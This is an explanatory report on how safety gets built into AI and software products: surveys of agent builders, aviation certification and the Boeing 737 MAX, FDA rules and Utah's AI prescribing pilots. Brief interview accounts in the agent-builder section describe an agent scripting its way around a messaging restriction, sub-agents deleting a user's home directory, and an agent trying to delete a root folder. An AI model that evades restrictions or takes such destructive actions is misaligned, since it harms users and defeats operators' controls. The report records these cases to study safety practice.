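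This reliance is common among companies that build agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as databases. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) studied 20 agents that were in use or being trialled. Seventeen ran on closed models, whose inner workings the supplier keeps private, and 14 of the 20 teams used models without further training. The team behind a healthcare agent protected medical records partly through a contract that forbids the supplier from training on them. It is harder to write a contract that guarantees sound answers.

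The supplier can also change the model after the deployer has tested it. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build agents for software engineering. One said that a new model version can make a whole system better or worse even when the team has changed nothing. The deployer's earlier test results may then no longer apply.

Some suppliers expect their customers to handle safety. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of public documentation for 30 agents, found that consumer agents came with built-in safeguards, but that platforms for building agents left safeguards to the customer. If the customer is relying on the platform's reputation, the supplier and the customer may each assume that the other has dealt with the danger.

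### Shortages of staff, money and guidance

In Gao and colleagues' survey, 83% of respondents agreed that a lack of staff made safety work difficult, and 74% said the same about a lack of money and time. One interviewee worked at a small company without a big budget, and another had no safety specialist to consult. Most respondents agreed with every challenge on the list, so the exact percentages matter less than the broader finding that respondents are familiar with these shortages.

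Even a well-funded team can lack guidance on safety. Some 79% agreed that unclear safety policies were a challenge. One interviewee's company banned "untrusted" third-party software libraries without defining the word, so the team, which also had deadlines to meet, sometimes had to decide for itself what counted as untrusted.

Safeguards can also make the product worse, and 64% of respondents called this trade-off a challenge. In ordinary software, quality work mostly competes with features for time and money. An AI safeguard may also block useful answers or slow the system down, which adds to *c*, the cost of keeping a safety property.

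The trade-off is sharper for agents, because the usual way to make one safer is to let it do less. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 people building agents at IBM and asked each to rank five risks relevant to their product. They ranked risks highly mostly for commercial reasons: the risk would make the agent worse at its task (14 people), put off users (13) or cause failures in live use (12). Eleven mentioned breaking regulations. Asked what held safety work back, 22 mentioned the engineering cost, 15 said some risks were another team's responsibility, 12 mentioned lost performance and nine mentioned time pressure. One had postponed work on the risk that the agent would exploit users' trust, because it was "much longer along the road map."

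IBM has an AI ethics board, and the researchers recruited only people who had already worked on these risks. Teams elsewhere may do less.

Lyu and colleagues heard blunter accounts. "Everyone knows it is dangerous," one interviewee said, "but for efficiency, we run with our eyes closed." Another described an agent that spent nearly an hour writing scripts until it got around a restriction on broadcasting messages. In a third account, an agent started several thousand sub-agents, which lost track of their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. The paper doesn't report how many teams had such problems. In its follow-up survey of 80 people, about 81% thought it effective to enforce the most important limits outside the model, for example by restricting which files an agent can reach. They were rating the idea and may not have adopted it.

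Commercial motives still make products somewhat safer. Pan and colleagues found that teams put correct output ahead of security, but six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access to data, and three kept them in isolated test environments. Customers notice when an agent is unreliable, so teams limit what it can do, and those limits also prevent some serious accidents.

These teams seem to have much less trouble with governance than with technical performance. Of 29 survey respondents with agents in use, 38% named technical performance as their biggest challenge, 17% compliance and user trust, and 3% transparency and governance. However, the question was about difficulty rather than importance, and a team that makes no effort on governance won't find it difficult.

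### When somebody outside the team asks

Teams did more safety work when a client, an auditor or another department asked for something specific. One of Gao and colleagues' interviewees, who built AI products for banks, masked customers' sensitive information before giving it to the model, because privacy is a priority in banking. Another documented the choice of model, its robustness and the team's work on risks because the company's auditors required it. A third consulted the legal or compliance team about sensitive customer data and said, "if they say no, I just stop." Most of the other safety work in the study involved no one with the power to refuse.

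Agent builders gave similar examples. An IBM interviewee prioritized keeping personal data away from outside tools because clients always worried about it. The company's cybersecurity team caught another interviewee's agent trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its files. Pan and colleagues found that regulations against sharing sensitive data led some teams to use open models, which a company can run on its own machines.

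Most of these demands concerned privacy. When a bank buys an AI product, its customers are third parties, but the bank has to answer to them, to its regulators and perhaps to a court if their data leaks. The interviewees gave no comparable example of a client demanding protection for strangers whom a user might harm on purpose. It is also unclear from the bank example how much influence came from the buyer and how much from the regulator, since banks have both commercial and legal reasons to protect data.

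An outside rule may affect only the work an engineer considers their own. One IBM interviewee, whose agent handled questions about credit cards, said that because of regulations "mistakes are not tolerable for this product." They also said that all they could do was make the agent as reproducible as possible, and that regulatory matters beyond this were "not really my concern."

### Better engineering or more paperwork?

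Two studies from 2026 looked at teams whose work falls under laws or formal safety standards. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (Wang, Groth and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 14 people in the European Union about the data quality that the EU's privacy law and AI Act require. Ten worked with data or models, and four had compliance roles at audit firms. Most interviewees said that audits, legal duties and fear of fines drove their work. One said that a big fine would probably bankrupt the company, "so we are extra careful."

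Teams put much of this care into documents. An interviewee at a bank spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report. Another said the team mapped where its data came from only "when something goes wrong." One compliance specialist said some teams felt "free to do whatever we want" between a design's approval and its next major review.

Regulation also changed some engineering decisions, at least in principle. The researchers asked interviewees what they would do with a promising dataset of unclear origin. Several said they would block it, even under pressure from management, until someone confirmed that using it was legal. Another said they might still run experiments with it to see if it helped. These answers may be optimistic, since it is easier to refuse a manager in a hypothetical scenario than in practice.

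Interviewees were less firm about a model that performs badly for one group of people. One wanted to fix such faults but said the business still wanted the model live, so "it becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision." Interviewees may be firmer about whether a dataset is legal because a team can get a yes or no answer before using it. Several said that fairness fixes rarely had clear criteria for success, which lets a manager accept almost any result.

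Sometimes the law required more than the engineers could deliver, so the product didn't fully comply. For example, a person can ask a company to delete their data, but traces may remain in older datasets and in models already trained on them. Retraining a model for every request could be too expensive or impossible.

Car companies have treated safety as an engineering problem for much longer. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and three researchers about the systems that let cars detect and track objects. International standards cover both malfunctions and hazards that arise when a system works as designed, such as a camera that sees poorly in bad weather. The difficulty is keeping up with the standards as the product changes. When engineers retrain a model or replace a sensor, they need to update the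 requirements, recalibrate the system and repeat tests. If they postpone this work, the safety documents no longer match the system. Saeeda and Abraham call the backlog "requirements debt."

The study doesn't measure the size of the backlog or report whether any company released a car with outdated safety evidence. Many of the causes it proposes rest on one or two quotations, and the researchers asked specifically about changing requirements and the challenges these create. The problem is still plausible, because teams can change a model faster than they can gather evidence that it is safe.

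Neither study compared regulated teams with similar unregulated ones, so they can't show how much regulation improved the products. Their interviews suggest that regulation changes engineering most when somebody must approve a specific step, such as using a dataset, before the team can continue. When a team can assemble the evidence afterwards, it may produce a good report without changing the product much. Approval before release also loses value as the model changes. Car companies struggle to keep their evidence current even for systems they update themselves. A deployer whose supplier can replace the model has less control over when its evidence goes out of date.

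## How does certification make a safety property binding?

Certification is a formal finding, by a regulator or a body it recognizes, that a product meets a standard and may be used. Aviation is the best-documented example for software. No airline can carry passengers in a new type of airliner until an authority has approved the design. That authority is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

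Rushby (2011) explains in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that the FAA certifies only complete aircraft or engines, not their software alone, because many dangerous situations arise when supposedly separate systems interact unexpectedly.

### From hazard to assurance level

Engineers start with the aircraft rather than the code. They list its functions, such as braking and fuel management, and ask what would happen if each one stopped, went wrong or started when it shouldn't. Losing a function is often the mildest of these failures. A pilot can see that a blank altitude display has failed, but a wrong altitude may look normal.

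The engineers then classify each failure by its effect. The FAA's guidance, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), has five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic", which means two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane. Failures with worse effects must be rarer. A catastrophic failure must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) or less per flight hour, and no single fault may be able to cause it.

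Rushby gives one explanation for the figure, based on a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about 10 million hours in all. If each aircraft has 10 systems with 10 potentially catastrophic failures apiece, it has 100 such failures. To expect none of them in the fleet's lifetime, engineers must keep each one rarer than about once in a billion hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness reaches the same figure by dividing a target of one accident per 10 million hours among 100 failures. Many modern fleets are much larger than 100 aircraft, so the figure is now mostly a convention.

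Nobody can test for such a low probability directly, because a single aircraft would have to fly for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours. For complex systems, the FAA therefore accepts evidence about how carefully the developer specified, built and checked the software. The usual standard is DO-178C, which the industry bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011. It grades software from Level A to Level E according to the worst failure the software could cause.

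The table combines the FAA's probabilities with the number of objectives a team must meet at each level, taken from *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (Umer, 2025). The figures for independent checks, which someone other than the item's developer must carry out, come from Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*.

| Level | Worst failure | Highest probability per flight hour (order of magnitude) | Objectives | Needing an independent check |
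|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: multiple deaths | 10⁻⁹ | 71 | 33 |
| B | Hazardous: a few serious or fatal injuries | 10⁻⁷ | 69 | 21 |
| C | Major: distress, possibly injuries | 10⁻⁵ | 62 | 8 |
| D | Minor: some discomfort | 10⁻³ | 26 | 5 |
| E | No safety effect | No limit | 0 | 0 |

DO-178C is formally only one way to satisfy the law. But under EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, an applicant who uses DO-178C should satisfy every objective for the assigned level.

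The probabilities apply to failures of the aircraft's functions, while the objectives concern the correctness of the software. It isn't obvious why meeting more objectives should make failures rarer by any particular factor. Rushby offers a way to connect the two:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is flawed) × P(failure, if it is flawed).

Nuclear regulators assume that software is flawed and require enough testing to show that its chance of failing is typically below one in 1,000. Aviation regulators assume that flawed software will fail, so safety depends entirely on avoiding flaws. Under that assumption, software that meets the Level A objectives would need to have only about a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a dangerous flaw.

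Rushby doubts that Level A certification provides as much assurance as the official target seems to imply. Known incidents suggest a failure rate for recent software of around 10⁻⁷ per hour or worse. Extensive testing of whole systems may keep the chance that flawed software fails below one in 1,000, which leaves a chance of about one in 10,000 that Level A software is flawed. That would still be very good software, but the assurance is 100,000 times weaker than the target seems to imply. The estimate is rough, and it concerns DO-178B, the previous version of the standard.

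### The evidence file and the decision

The team starts by writing a Plan for Software Aspects of Certification, which states the level of each component and how the team will meet the objectives. Other plans cover development and testing. The team then keeps records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. An assessor can use these records to trace any requirement to a test result, or any piece of code back to the requirement it implements.

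Synopsys, which sells code-checking tools, describes a certification with about 1,300 software requirements. Teams typically write one test procedure for every two to four requirements, so this project would have needed roughly 325 to 650 procedures. The team also has to write and review the requirements, design, code and test documents.

*Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019) describes a process in which the developer produces the evidence and evaluators called designated engineering representatives examine it at four stages of development. The certification authority oversees the evaluators. In the United States, the FAA approves these representatives, but Rushby notes that the companies concerned employ them.

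At the end, the authority approves or refuses the aircraft. *Safety certification of airborne software* (Dodd and Habli, 2012) describes the audits as time-consuming and their outcome as unpredictable.

The early plan and the staged reviews make it hard to drop safety work quietly. In the Swedish companies described earlier, a manager could abandon a quality requirement late in the project because nobody outside the company was waiting for it. An avionics manager who abandons an objective has to explain the omission to an assessor who has already seen the plan.

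### Moving a function from Level D to Level A

Suppose a program estimates the fuel in each tank and displays the figure as a backup to the main gauges. A wrong figure would be a nuisance, so the program is Level D. If the manufacturer then lets the program control the valves that feed the engines, a fault could cut off fuel to all the engines at once, so the program moves to Level A.

The team must meet 45 more objectives, and the number needing an independent check rises from five to 33. According to AFuzion, a certification consultancy, the step from D to C already adds stricter reviews, tests of the detailed low-level requirements, and tests that run every statement in the code. Levels B and A add more demanding tests of the program's decisions.

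Take a rule that opens a valve if the tank is low and the pump works, or if the crew has pressed an override. At Level C, one test that makes the program open the valve is enough to run that instruction. At Level B, the team must also test a case where the rule keeps the valve shut. At Level A, it must show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome on its own, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC). This takes at least four tests:

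| Tank low | Pump works | Override pressed | Valve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Opens |
| No | Yes | No | Stays shut |
| Yes | No | No | Stays shut |
| Yes | No | Yes | Opens |

The first two tests differ only in the tank, the first and third only in the pump, and the last two only in the override. The team must derive its tests from the requirements rather than the code. If the code contains a branch that no requirement covers, the tests will probably miss it, and the team will have to explain or remove it.

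AFuzion estimates that Level C costs 35% more than Level D, Level B 10% more than Level C, and Level A 5% more than Level B. At those rates, a program that costs $1 million at Level D would cost about $1.56 million at Level A. Upgrading a finished program probably costs more, because the team has to reconstruct records it never kept.

Other estimates give the total cost rather than the increase. Synopsys puts certification at $25 to $100 per line of code and says scrutiny of the most critical code can double this. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of work on a software-verification tool, reports about $100 per line at Level A and an output of 3 to 12 lines a day per engineer. It puts the cost of fully certifying a complex Level A system at more than $25 million and the time at typically five or more years.

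AFuzion and Synopsys both sell to companies seeking certification, so their figures are best treated as rough estimates. Some of the expense may come from how companies organize the work. Umer compared two similar aerospace projects, one run in short development cycles and the other in the traditional sequence of stages. The project with short cycles needed 76% less effort per requirement while meeting the Level A objectives. With only two projects, other differences between them could explain some of the gap.

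### Why the threat of refusal works

As the earlier inequality showed, a regulator's power to refuse a product gives the developer a strong reason to comply. Suppose the Level A work for an airliner costs $25 million and the aircraft would earn its manufacturer $5 billion. Skipping the work is worthwhile financially only if the chance of refusal is below $25 million / $5 billion, or 0.5%. Since the authority expects evidence for every objective, the chance of refusal without that work is close to 100%.

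A regulator can refuse certification because evidence is missing, even if nobody has found a fault. Refusal is costly for the manufacturer because it comes after the manufacturer has paid for development but before it has sold any aircraft. Software suppliers face the same pressure through their contracts.

But a product can have a complete certification file and still be dangerous. The threat of being refused certification pushes developers to address only the hazards that engineers have identified and classified correctly. If engineers miss a hazard or underestimate its severity, an inadequate product is almost certain to pass.

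### Railways, medical software and cars

Other industries also grade software by the harm it could do, but they differ in who decides whether the product can be sold or used.

| Product | Main software standard | Grades, from least to most demanding | Who decides before sale or use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway signaling in Europe | EN 50716, successor to EN 50128 | Basic integrity, then safety integrity levels 1 to 4 | A safety authority, after independent assessment |
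| Medical devices | IEC 62304 | Classes A to C | A regulator or recognized body, for most higher-risk devices |
| Cars in Europe | ISO 26262 | Automotive safety integrity levels A to D | A government approval authority |
| Cars in the United States | ISO 26262 | The same | The manufacturer |

A is the most demanding grade in aviation but the least demanding in medical software and cars. Under IEC 62304, the medical software standard, the grade depends on how badly the software could injure someone. For cars, it also depends on how often the dangerous situation arises and whether the driver could control it.

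In the United States, a carmaker certifies that its own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards don't require ISO 26262, which manufacturers follow voluntarily or because their customers ask for it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tests some cars after they go on sale, investigates defects and can order recalls.

A carmaker that skips safety work therefore risks expensive recalls, fines and lawsuits, but only if somebody finds the defect. For cars, the burden of proof also falls on the regulator. An aircraft can't enter service until its manufacturer has shown that it is safe enough, while an American car can stay on sale until the regulator has evidence against it. Self-certification is quicker and requires fewer officials, but buyers and other road users bear the risk while that evidence accumulates.

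### Does certification make products safer?

Airliner software has an excellent safety record. Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had attributed a crash in passenger service to software error, although software had contributed to one accident with serious injuries and to several incidents. Software had also prevented many deaths by improving ground-proximity warnings, which had largely eliminated crashes in which disoriented pilots flew a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes had previously caused half of all aviation deaths.

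In an FAA-funded study, *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (2016), Heimdahl, Leveson and colleagues concluded that avionics software was "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive." Most of the industry staff they polled thought their company's standard was effective. But people who use a standard every day are not neutral judges of it, and few can have seen how similar software turns out without it.

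The effect of certification on airliners' good safety record is hard to separate from other causes, because there are no uncertified airliners for comparison. Airlines don't want to buy aircraft with a reputation for crashing, and manufacturers expect lawsuits after a crash. Investigators look into every accident and incident, and engineers use the findings to improve later designs. Rushby adds that a few experienced companies build most aircraft systems, that designs change slowly, and that companies don't publish the internal data researchers would need to study the standard's effect.

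Researchers disagree about whether standards make companies more careful. A National Academies report suggested that much of the benefit of DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, might come from the safety culture its rules induce. Heimdahl and colleagues replied that the standard reflects a culture the industry already had. If they are right, an industry without that culture would gain less from adopting similar rules.

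According to Rushby, essentially all failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. Most DO-178 objectives concern whether the code matches the requirements, and the standard relies on a separate process to get the aircraft's requirements right. A crash from either cause would lead to lawsuits and lost customers, so the near absence of failures from programming errors suggests that the checks themselves do something to prevent them. This evidence is indirect, since programming errors may also be easier to find than wrong requirements.

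### How the Boeing 737 MAX passed

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had given the MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had, which changed how it handled when its nose was pitched steeply up. To compensate, Boeing added a software function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down.

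MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. In both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly. The FAA (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues in its review before the aircraft returned to service.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in September 2019 that Boeing had classified an unintended activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major," two classes below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognize the problem and correct it. It had tested this assumption in a simulator, but without the other alarms that a faulty sensor would set off at the same time.

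This classification made the single sensor formally acceptable, because the rule against single faults applies only to catastrophic failures. The rules also allow a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A fleet of 300 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, could therefore have about nine such failures a year and still meet the target, which is tolerable only if pilots can cope every time.

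The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees authorized to act on its behalf. An international panel reviewed the certification in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). According to AVweb's *Review Panel*, the panel found that the FAA had delegated too much and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function. The Insurance Journal (2019) reports that the panel also found the FAA had assigned too few specialists, who knew too little about MCAS. The aviation news outlet AIN (2019) reports that the panel found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff doing certification work.

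The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed the accidents on Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and on the FAA's oversight. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, the committee found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, airlines and pilots, and that staff were under visible schedule pressure.

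Both investigations have limits. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the House report, and the committee's Republicans called it partisan. The international panel did not need its members to agree on every finding, so some findings may represent a minority view, as Engineering News' *Regulators' 737 Max approval faulted by international experts* points out. But both investigations criticized Boeing's conduct and the FAA's oversight, and the panel included experts from the FAA itself, NASA and nine other authorities, so those shared conclusions seem fairly secure.

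Before the crashes, Rushby gave a reasonable defense of delegation: company employees could know a system better than outsiders, and using them allowed more people to check the work. Rushby acknowledged that it might look like the "fox guarding the henhouse." Delegation depends on employees being free to object and on the regulator knowing enough to question their conclusions. The panel found problems with both conditions at Boeing and the FAA.

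The FAA kept its power over the aircraft after approving it. It grounded the MAX for 20 months after the second crash. In 2020, Congress passed a certification reform law that called for manufacturers to clearly document failures and how quickly pilots respond to them. The FAA's 2024 guidance implements that instruction.

### Does certification reward documents over safety?

Critics argue that certification teaches companies to produce documents that satisfy an assessor, whether or not the product is safe. Rushby cites a Nimrod military aircraft that crashed in 2006. It had a safety case, but an independent review found the document worthless. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where serious safety issues persisted despite formal compliance.

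The standard also rarely explains why its objectives are enough. In *Explicate '78*, prepared for the FAA, NASA researchers Holloway and Graydon (2018) tried to write out the argument implicit in DO-178C. At Level D, for example, a team must show that its software requirements are accurate and consistent, comply with the system's requirements and can be traced to them. Holloway and Graydon found no explanation of why this is sufficient. An assessor who knows only that an objective is mandatory may not notice when a particular product meets it but is still unsafe.

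Developers can also meet a test target without testing the software well. Heimdahl and colleagues warn that a contractor can, deliberately or by accident, structure its code so that MC/DC is easier to achieve, which leaves the team with poor tests. They doubt that the benefits of MC/DC justify its cost but recommend keeping it until someone develops a better method.

Defenders reply that outsiders can't check what nobody has written down. *From Waterfallish Aerospace Certification onto Agile Certifiable Iterations* (2025) accepts that documentation makes aviation software expensive but considers it fully justified, because precise requirements lead to more thorough testing and make software easier to reuse. Kierans and colleagues argue that these records let authorities audit a company and that documentation has helped aviation innovate by reducing uncertainty about liability. They offer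 little evidence that it helped innovation, but their point about audits is hard to dispute.

The 737 MAX case gives both sides some support. Its certification file contained a hazard assessment that somebody could have challenged, and most software projects don't produce one. But Boeing rated the hazard as less severe than it was, so the team could do all the later work correctly and still leave the aircraft dependent on one sensor.

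### What certification needs to work

Certification requires a reasonably complete list of hazards that the regulator and the industry agree on. In aviation, everybody agrees that a crash is a catastrophe, and decades of accident reports describe how crashes happen. AI has no such list. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares early safety frameworks from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Both covered cyberattacks, biological threats and models acting autonomously, but only OpenAI's listed persuasion, and only Google DeepMind's listed AI that speeds up AI research. McDermid and colleagues add that Google DeepMind's categories aren't hazards in the engineering sense, because most of the capabilities they describe can be harmful or harmless depending on how they are used.

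The product's use must also be limited to defined settings, because the same machine can be dangerous in one place and fairly safe in another. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it may touch frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers must limit its force. In a factory the people most at risk are probably maintenance workers, who must be able to switch off its autonomy before they approach.

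ISO 26262 lets engineers assess a component before they know which car it will go into. But McDermid and colleagues report that this was difficult even for an electric motor, because carmakers could install it in several arrangements and the engineers had to analyze them all. A general-purpose AI model has far more possible uses than a motor. The FAA avoids much of this difficulty by approving a complete aircraft for use within the operating limits in its flight manual.

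An assessor also needs a standard that a product can fail. The standard does not always have to be a probability. The FAA exempts certain emergency evacuation equipment from its probability targets because evacuations vary too much to calculate the odds. It instead requires particular design features or demonstrations that the equipment is reliable. A regulator could treat some AI hazards the same way, for example by requiring that an operator can always shut a system down. The regulator would still need a test that shows whether the shutdown works, but the AI teams described earlier often had no agreed measure of safety.

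Such standards take years to write. The committee that updated DO-178B first met in March 2005 and finished in November 2011, and the authorities recognized the new documents in 2013. Aviation can work at this pace because, as Rushby notes, new generations of aircraft arrive 10 or 20 years apart. AI developers release new models several times a year, so a standard that describes particular techniques could be obsolete before it takes effect.

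Finally, the regulator needs enough expert staff to challenge the developer's account. DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification* reports that the international panel found the FAA lacked the people and expertise to oversee MCAS, even though the agency had been certifying aircraft for decades. A new AI regulator would have to recruit from a small pool of specialists, many of whom work for the developers. It could delegate checks to those developers, but it would still need enough specialists of its own to recognize hazards that a developer had omitted or underrated.

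## What happens when an AI system must be approved before use?

Medical software, driverless cars and aircraft equipment often need official permission before anyone can use them, and AI now appears in all three. Regulators in these fields are adapting rules they wrote for older technology. Whether a developer faces the rules often depends on what it says its product is for.

### How medical AI reaches the US market

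The FDA sorts medical devices, including software, into three classes by risk. Most devices in the lowest class need no review before sale. The others usually take one of three routes.

| Route | Typical product | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Moderate-risk device similar to one already on sale | "Substantial equivalence" to the earlier device, often without a clinical trial |
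| De Novo classification | New kind of device with low or moderate risk | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, often with clinical data |
| Premarket approval | Highest-risk device | Reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, usually from clinical trials |

Approval can require substantial evidence. In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs without a doctor having to interpret them. Because it was a new kind of device, it went through the De Novo pathway, and its developer ran a trial with 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. Once such a product is on sale, however, a competitor can apply for 510(k) clearance by comparing its own program with it.

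The great majority of AI devices have used the 510(k) route. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (Nature Medicine, 2024) looked for published clinical validation of 521 authorized AI devices and found none for 226 of them, or 43%. Only 22 had been tested in a randomized trial. Some developers may have given the FDA clinical data that they never published, so the share of devices without clinical validation is probably below 43%.

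A 2025 analysis in JAMA Health Forum linked 60 of 950 AI devices to 182 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, and devices without reported clinical validation had more recalls. Recalls this early suggest that the review missed faults that soon appeared in ordinary use, although a recall can mean a minor software fix, and people have more chances to notice a fault in a widely used product.

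### Approving updates in advance

A developer normally has to return to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for AI devices, which developers may want to retrain often. In 2022 Congress let the FDA approve some changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan." The plan describes the intended changes, their risks, and how the developer will test each one.

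For example, a plan might let a developer retrain a program on images from a new scanner, provided the program still finds at least 90% of tumors in a fixed set of test images. If it finds only 88%, the developer can't release the update under the plan. The approval therefore still limits which later versions the developer can release, although the developer runs the tests.

A plan like this is harder to write for a product built on another company's general-purpose model, because the supplier may change the model without asking. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI, which produces text or images. The law firm Katten notes that manufacturers may have to monitor the underlying model as well as their own product.

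The paper also suggests grading devices by how independently they act and how much their output matters to a patient's care. Developers would then show a device's competence first on benchmarks and then in clinical use. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA took some inspiration from how clinicians earn their credentials.

None of this binds developers yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a request for feedback, which drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

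### The stated purpose decides

Under US law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, with some exceptions. One covers software that advises a health professional who can independently review the reasons for its advice. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

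People may use a chatbot for those things anyway. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reported after the August paper that consumer AI tools were multiplying but that no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone (2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*) that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. A person who asks a chatbot about a drug dose is therefore relying on a product the FDA has not cleared for that purpose.

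Starting from the maker's purpose when deciding what counts as a medical device keeps the FDA from having to review every product that could influence a medical decision, including search engines and encyclopedias. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) urges the agency to leave out tools that do not meet the legal definition of a device.

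But the rule discourages safety work. Suppose a developer tests its chatbot on medication questions, fixes the errors and advertises the product as reliable for patients choosing a dose. It is much more likely to need FDA permission than a developer that does no testing and prints a disclaimer. A developer can still test without making the claim, but then it gives up much of the commercial reward for the work.

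### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has tried a narrower kind of permission. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set aside a state rule for one company and one product for up to 12 months, with at most two extensions. The agency that regulates the field must also sign. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the arrangement.

In October 2026, a pilot began in which an AI from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatment. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), patients verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. They receive a treatment plan within 10 to 15 minutes. The AI can choose only from approved creams and similar topical treatments, and it must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

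The physicians' role shrinks in stages:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to the 500th | Review every decision after the AI has issued the prescription |
| 3 | Later patients | Check a regular sample, plus cases with reported problems |

Published accounts of the review stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third. For the same stages, the state and the company describe two physicians, reviews at least weekly and a monthly sample of 10%.

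To advance, the AI must agree with physicians in at least 95% of cases and must never miss a "hard stop," a condition that rules out treatment. The company says there must also be no serious adverse events and that the state must approve each step in writing. The company must report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and after such an event physicians go back to reviewing every prescription. The company must also have insurance, or set aside its own funds, to cover harm the AI causes.

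These terms have all four signs of a release condition. They also require the company to earn each reduction in supervision, whereas a single approval would decide the level of supervision before anyone had used the product.

However, the first stage is too small to reveal rare harms. If none of 100 patients has a serious reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of patients. If none of 500 patients does, the upper limit is about 0.6%. The agreement test is also imprecise, because an AI that agrees with physicians 93% of the time in the long run would have about a 29% chance of scoring 95% or better on 100 cases.

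Agreement with physicians is also only a proxy for whether patients get the right treatment. If the AI and the physicians overlook the same unusual condition, they will still agree. These weaknesses seem tolerable for acne creams, since most mistakes would be mild and reversible. The Utah office says it requires more evidence when the possible harm is greater.

### A harder test with riskier drugs

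An earlier Utah pilot involves more dangerous medicines. Since January 2026 the company Doctronic has used an AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 drugs, including blood thinners. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

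If 250 renewals were spread evenly over 190 drugs, each drug would have fewer than two. The state later changed the agreement so that each group of medicines needs 250 renewals of its own before it can advance. It also removed two drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats.

State officials set up this pilot without consulting the state's physician licensing board, whose head told Perrone that he and his colleagues learned of it from the news. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended suspending the program immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. Officials refused. They replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory.

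The board has since gained some influence. It now has a working group that comments on proposals, and the state plans to have outside evaluators vet new ones. But the decision still rests with an office whose mandate includes both protecting the public and fostering innovation, a tension the FAA has also faced.

So far the stages have slowed the company down. Perrone reported in July that physicians were still reviewing all of Doctronic's renewals, six months after launch. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, recorded no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also reported that outside testers had found ways a malicious user might exploit the system, and that the office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told Perrone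 that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch instead of trusting the company.

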